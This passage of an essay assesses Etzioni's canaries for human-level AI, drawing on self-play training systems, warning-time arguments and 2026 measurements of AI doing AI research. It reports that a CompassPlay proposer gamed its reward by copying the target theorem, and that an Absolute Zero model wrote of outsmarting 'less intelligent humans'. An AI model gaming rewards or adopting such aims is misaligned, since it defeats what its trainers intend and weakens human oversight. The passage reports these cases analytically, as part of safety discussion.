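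Even with a filter, difficulty is a poor guide to whether a task is worth learning. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) notes that when one model proposes theorems for another to prove, the proposer tends to produce artificially complicated ones of no fundamental interest.

*CompassPlay* (2026), a direct successor to Absolute Zero, addresses this by rewarding a task if training on it would change the model's parameters in roughly the same direction as training on 32 existing mathematics problems. Compared with the original reward, this raised average scores by 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics, although the mathematics gain was no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The improvement came from adding human guidance about what to learn. In a theorem-proving version, the proposer was shown the theorem that its proposals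 had to resemble, and it exploited the new reward by copying that theorem. By the 75th round, 96 percent of the eligible proposals were near-copies, and the researchers had to add a term for novelty.

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), another successor, lets the machine define more of the problem. The proposer explores a simulated environment, such as a set of everyday apps, then decides on a task and carries it out. It saves the final state of the environment, and the solver succeeds if it reaches a matching state. The proposer can also save steps along the way, which earn the solver partial credit. In the app environment, a model trained on these tasks completed 59.7 percent of the test tasks, compared with 62.7 percent for one trained on tasks written by people. People had spent five months writing that environment's tasks and checks.

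Absolute Zero falls just short of the narrow reading because people decided what counts as success in every task. Explorer-Zero meets it because its proposer sets the success criterion for each task, though only inside small worlds that people built and with rules that people wrote for comparing states.

Neither system meets the broad reading. Explorer-Zero's proposer is also trained with a reward that people designed. The reward is highest for tasks that the solver completes half the time, and it includes bonuses for more steps and more varied actions. One Absolute Zero model wrote, in the middle of a task, that the aim was to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues rightly flagged this as a safety concern, but report no sign that the model chose its tasks to serve that aim.

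## What the first canary is worth as a warning

Etzioni meant his canaries to show when people should start worrying about human-level AI. In his 2020 article, he argued that worry is premature while all the canaries are alive. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng had compared fear of evil AI to fear of overpopulation on Mars, and Etzioni considered Ng "entirely correct" as long as no canary had died. He also argued that once one died, people would have "ample time" to design off-switches and decide which lines AI must not cross.

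The advice to wait depends on the promise of ample time. Let $L$ be the time between the fall of the canary and the arrival of human-level AI, $D$ the time people take to notice the fall and agree on it, and $P$ the time they need to prepare. Waiting is safe only if

$$L \ge D + P$$

If agreement takes two years and preparation takes five, the canary has to fall at least seven years ahead. Etzioni gave no figures for these quantities and did not argue that $L$ was large. In the October 2020 interview with Stanford HAI, he said only that if no canary fell, the danger was still hypothetical, "Decades, maybe even centuries out."

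### While the canary lives

A living canary is reassuring only if human-level AI cannot arrive before the canary falls. On the narrow reading, it probably can't, because ordinary people can set up a learning problem, so an AI with the full range of human abilities could too. But both could happen in the same month, so the canary may give little warning. On the broad reading, human-level AI might arrive while the canary is still alive. An AI might match people at every task and still do only what they ask, since intelligence and autonomy are different things, as Etzioni had argued.

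Etzioni's judgement that the canary was nowhere near falling is also weak evidence. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) collects cases of inventors who misjudged their own fields. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, chose these cases because the experts were wrong, and he grants that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. He argues that experts feel equally sure whether a technology is near or far off, because all they know is that they can't yet see how to build it.

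### The pandemic analogy

The LessWrong reply *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence …”* accepted the first canary and said it would probably survive the next ten years. But it also said that once an impressive AI formulated learning problems "organically", human-level AI would probably be very close ($L$ is small). Since preparation might take many years ($P$ is large), starting then would be too late.

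The reply appeared as COVID-19 was spreading, and the critic used pandemic preparedness as an analogy. Suppose someone opposes funding the US disease-control agency because nobody knows when the next pandemic will come and a local epidemic will give warning first. The warning does come, but an agency funded only then has no time to train staff or build laboratories. The analogy weakens the promise of ample time, because even a perfectly reliable sign can come too late to be useful.

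The pandemic analogy is less convincing as a case for preparing early. Health officials know roughly what to expect from a pandemic, so they can stockpile masks that will be useful whichever virus arrives. In 2020 nobody knew how human-level AI would work. Etzioni could argue that safeguards for an unknown machine might be wasted, while courts and banks were already using AI that might discriminate. He also told Etchemendy that he was not suggesting people be "completely complacent", and he favoured research on cooperation between people and machines.

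This is a fair reason to have spent less on preparation in 2020 than the critic might have liked, but not a reason to wait for a canary. A commenter under the reply pointed out that some of the most useful preparation is finding out which lines of research lead to AI that people can control, and that this work helps only if it is done long before the AI arrives.

### Would people agree that it had fallen?

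Even a timely sign does little good if people spend the time arguing about it. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is valuable mainly because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, but people who notice it wait to see how others react.

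He predicted that human-level AI would have no fire alarm, meaning that any earlier sign of it would be open to dispute and people would keep disputing the signs until it arrived. He guessed that sceptics in the last years before then would say, among other things, that no AI was writing computer science papers. Sakana's AI Scientist was writing them by 2024, and people began to argue instead about whether the papers were any good.

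Etzioni's first canary supports much of this. The same system can meet the warning sign on the narrow reading and fail it on the broad one, and Etzioni's words fit both readings. That makes $D$ long, and perhaps endless. But Yudkowsky's argument shows only that there will be no sign that everyone accepts. A company or government could still, like a sprinkler that goes off without anyone's agreement, commit in advance to act on a particular measurement.

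### How to choose a canary

Etzioni called his list illustrative and did not explain how he chose it. A year later, *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) borrowed his metaphor and proposed a method for choosing canaries. Experts from several fields describe in interviews what current AI cannot do, and each limitation becomes a milestone. The experts then draw a causal graph, with an arrow from milestone A to milestone B wherever progress on A would allow progress on B. The canaries are the milestones with many arrows leading out of them, along with any bottleneck on the way to something important.

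Cremer and Whittlestone applied this method to high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as AI that matches an average adult at the mental skills needed for economically relevant work. They took their milestones from interviews with 25 experts and drew the graph's arrows themselves. They identified three candidate canaries: representing the separate parts of a situation so that they can be recombined, storing and reusing knowledge flexibly, and reasoning about things that cannot be seen, such as intentions. They stressed that this was only an illustration, since the method requires a group of experts to debate the graph.

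Etzioni's list falls short of this standard because he did not say which abilities each canary would unlock, or why it should come well before human-level AI. Self-driving cars and AI doctors look more like products at the end of the graph than milestones in the middle, because not much else depends on them. Formulating learning problems is a better canary, because a program that could do it could acquire new skills without waiting for a person to define each problem. Many other abilities should therefore depend on it.

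A machine that formulates its own learning problems would gain a cascade of new abilities only if it did this well. Absolute Zero's self-written exercises added about ten points to a small model's test scores, which is useful but hardly a cascade. Under Etzioni's wording, a machine meets the warning sign if it can formulate learning problems at all, even if it does so too poorly to gain much from them.

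Cremer and Whittlestone's candidate canaries are not obviously easier to date than Etzioni's first canary. People could argue for just as long about when a machine's memory became flexible. The method also assumes some delay between a canary's fall and what it warns of. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that progress could be very rapid in some cases, and they don't claim to have shown that there will be ample time.

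### Falling early and staying alive

Weak programs can meet the first canary's criterion because it doesn't require the learning problems to be good. POET was generating obstacle courses for simulated walkers in 2019, and the AI Scientist formulated a problem whose test data overlapped with its training data. Yudkowsky gave a general reason to expect this, which is that people don't know in advance which impressive feats have an easy shortcut, and machines will achieve those first. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but they also learned that chess was easier than they had thought.

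Cremer and Whittlestone would accept some false alarms, arguing that it is better to spend a little too much on watching the wrong milestone than to miss a change that transforms society. That makes more sense when the response is cheap, such as commissioning a study, than when it is to halt a research programme. If the canary falls every year, people will soon ignore it.

The opposite error is more dangerous, because the first canary can stay alive while AI becomes extremely capable. An AI could change the world, for better or worse, by solving only the problems people give it. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic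 mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. By the standard Etzioni applied to AlphaGo, the proof is little evidence of the first warning sign, because Bernhard Riemann posed the question. AlphaEvolve's speed-up of Gemini's training doesn't count either, because engineers chose the target.

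### Measuring by degrees

A canary gives only a yes-or-no warning, so it cannot show how fast things are changing, but several measurements from 2026 can. For example, Anthropic has estimated how much of its own AI research Claude carries out. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this estimate as information for the public about whether AI is building its own successors.

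*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's share on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the AI does most of the work from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. By this estimate, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

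A company's own model produced these ratings, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is too large to dismiss. It is less clear what the rise means for the canary. Doing most of a task from a high-level prompt resembles the division of labour in the narrow reading, except that the prompt may already contain the target. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The sessions covered all kinds of coding, not just AI research.

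Anthropic has also compared Claude's decisions about what to try next with its researchers' decisions at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested a similar skill more strictly in *TasteVal*. They gave AI models eight research problems, such as how to select training data for a language model. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the code so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt had 40 hours on one high-end chip. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who worked under the same conditions without AI help in designing experiments. The best human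 attempt on each problem was the baseline.

The score is a ratio of computing times. If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a result and a model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results had doubled only about every 14.6 months, so the apparent pace depends heavily on the measure. Jaffe and Sherburn also note that they chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, which much real research lacks.

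Unlike a canary, such a number can be used directly in a forecast. When Jaffe and Sherburn substituted their trend into an existing model of AI progress, the model's median date for AI far beyond human ability moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive, and it assumes that the trend will continue and that their tasks resemble work at the leading companies.

TasteVal gives every model its problem, though, so it leaves out the part of research that the canary is about. The forum post *TastyBench* calls that part, choosing which problem to work on, strategic taste. It is hard to measure because people disagree about which problems are good. Anthropic's alignment researchers built a test, TASTE, from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, with experts judging which proposal in each pair was better. Even after selecting for pairs on which experts agreed, the researchers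 estimated that another human researcher would agree with the test's answers only 77 percent of the time.

### Thresholds that come with a response

In their safety frameworks, AI companies go further than measurement and say what they will do if their models reach certain capabilities, such as tightening security or holding back a release. Jaffe and Sherburn note that the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all treat automated AI research as a capability to track. One possible threshold is AI doubling the speed of a company's own research. Anthropic judged in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

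A line like this is a more practical warning than Etzioni's canary because it sets a limit on a quantity, and a framework can specify who has to act when the quantity gets too high. Etzioni mentioned off-switches and red lines but didn't make anyone responsible for creating them. A system can also cross this line even if it only solves problems that people give it.

Anthropic's warning line, the point at which AI doubles the pace of research, is hard to measure because nobody can observe how fast the research would have gone without AI. The company making the estimate also wants to release its models, though it plans to let outside evaluators monitor some of its measurements from inside the company. The warning may also come late. If four years of work remain at the old speed when the pace doubles, only two years are left, and fewer if research keeps accelerating. Anthropic does not seem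 to count on having plenty of time. The Decoder quotes a report in which the company says it wants the world to be able to slow or pause the most advanced AI development so that alignment research, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend, can keep up.

### How much warning so far?

On the narrow reading, the best date for the first warning sign is early 2025, when the AI Scientist turned a workshop's theme into its own hypotheses, data and tests. That was five years after Etzioni's article. POET is older than the article but doesn't qualify, because people had fixed its task and its measure of success. The LessWrong critic's ten-year forecast could still be right, because it was about an "impressive" AI that formulated problems "organically", and the AI Scientist's work was neither reliable nor spontaneous.

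Under the narrow reading, the canary had given more than a year and a half of warning by December 2026. Nobody can say what share of the total that is, because researchers don't agree on what human-level AI would look like. Scienceline (2026) reports one expert's view that none of the proposed tests is satisfactory. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) answers yes. If that was right when the paper was published in February, $L$ was about a year. But 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists complex real-world tasks among the things models still struggle with, which would mean $L$ is still growing.

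On the broad reading, the first canary has not fallen, so it has given no warning. Etzioni's recent remarks fit that reading. In the 2026 interview with GeekWire, he called AI agents "still tools" and said that reliability was "still a ways off", because an agent might save someone an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one. He does not appear to have discussed the canaries in public since October 2020, so it is unknown whether he thinks the first one has fallen.

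Of the other three canaries, only the fourth has died. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only within limited areas, whereas a human driver can go anywhere. AI systems answer medical questions and suggest diagnoses, but none does the whole of a doctor's job. The test for the fourth canary was whether an assistant such as Amazon's Alexa could hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic, and chatbots have done that since about 2023. Etzioni said worry was premature only until the canaries started dying, so by his own standard it stopped being premature when the fourth died, whatever one decides about the first.
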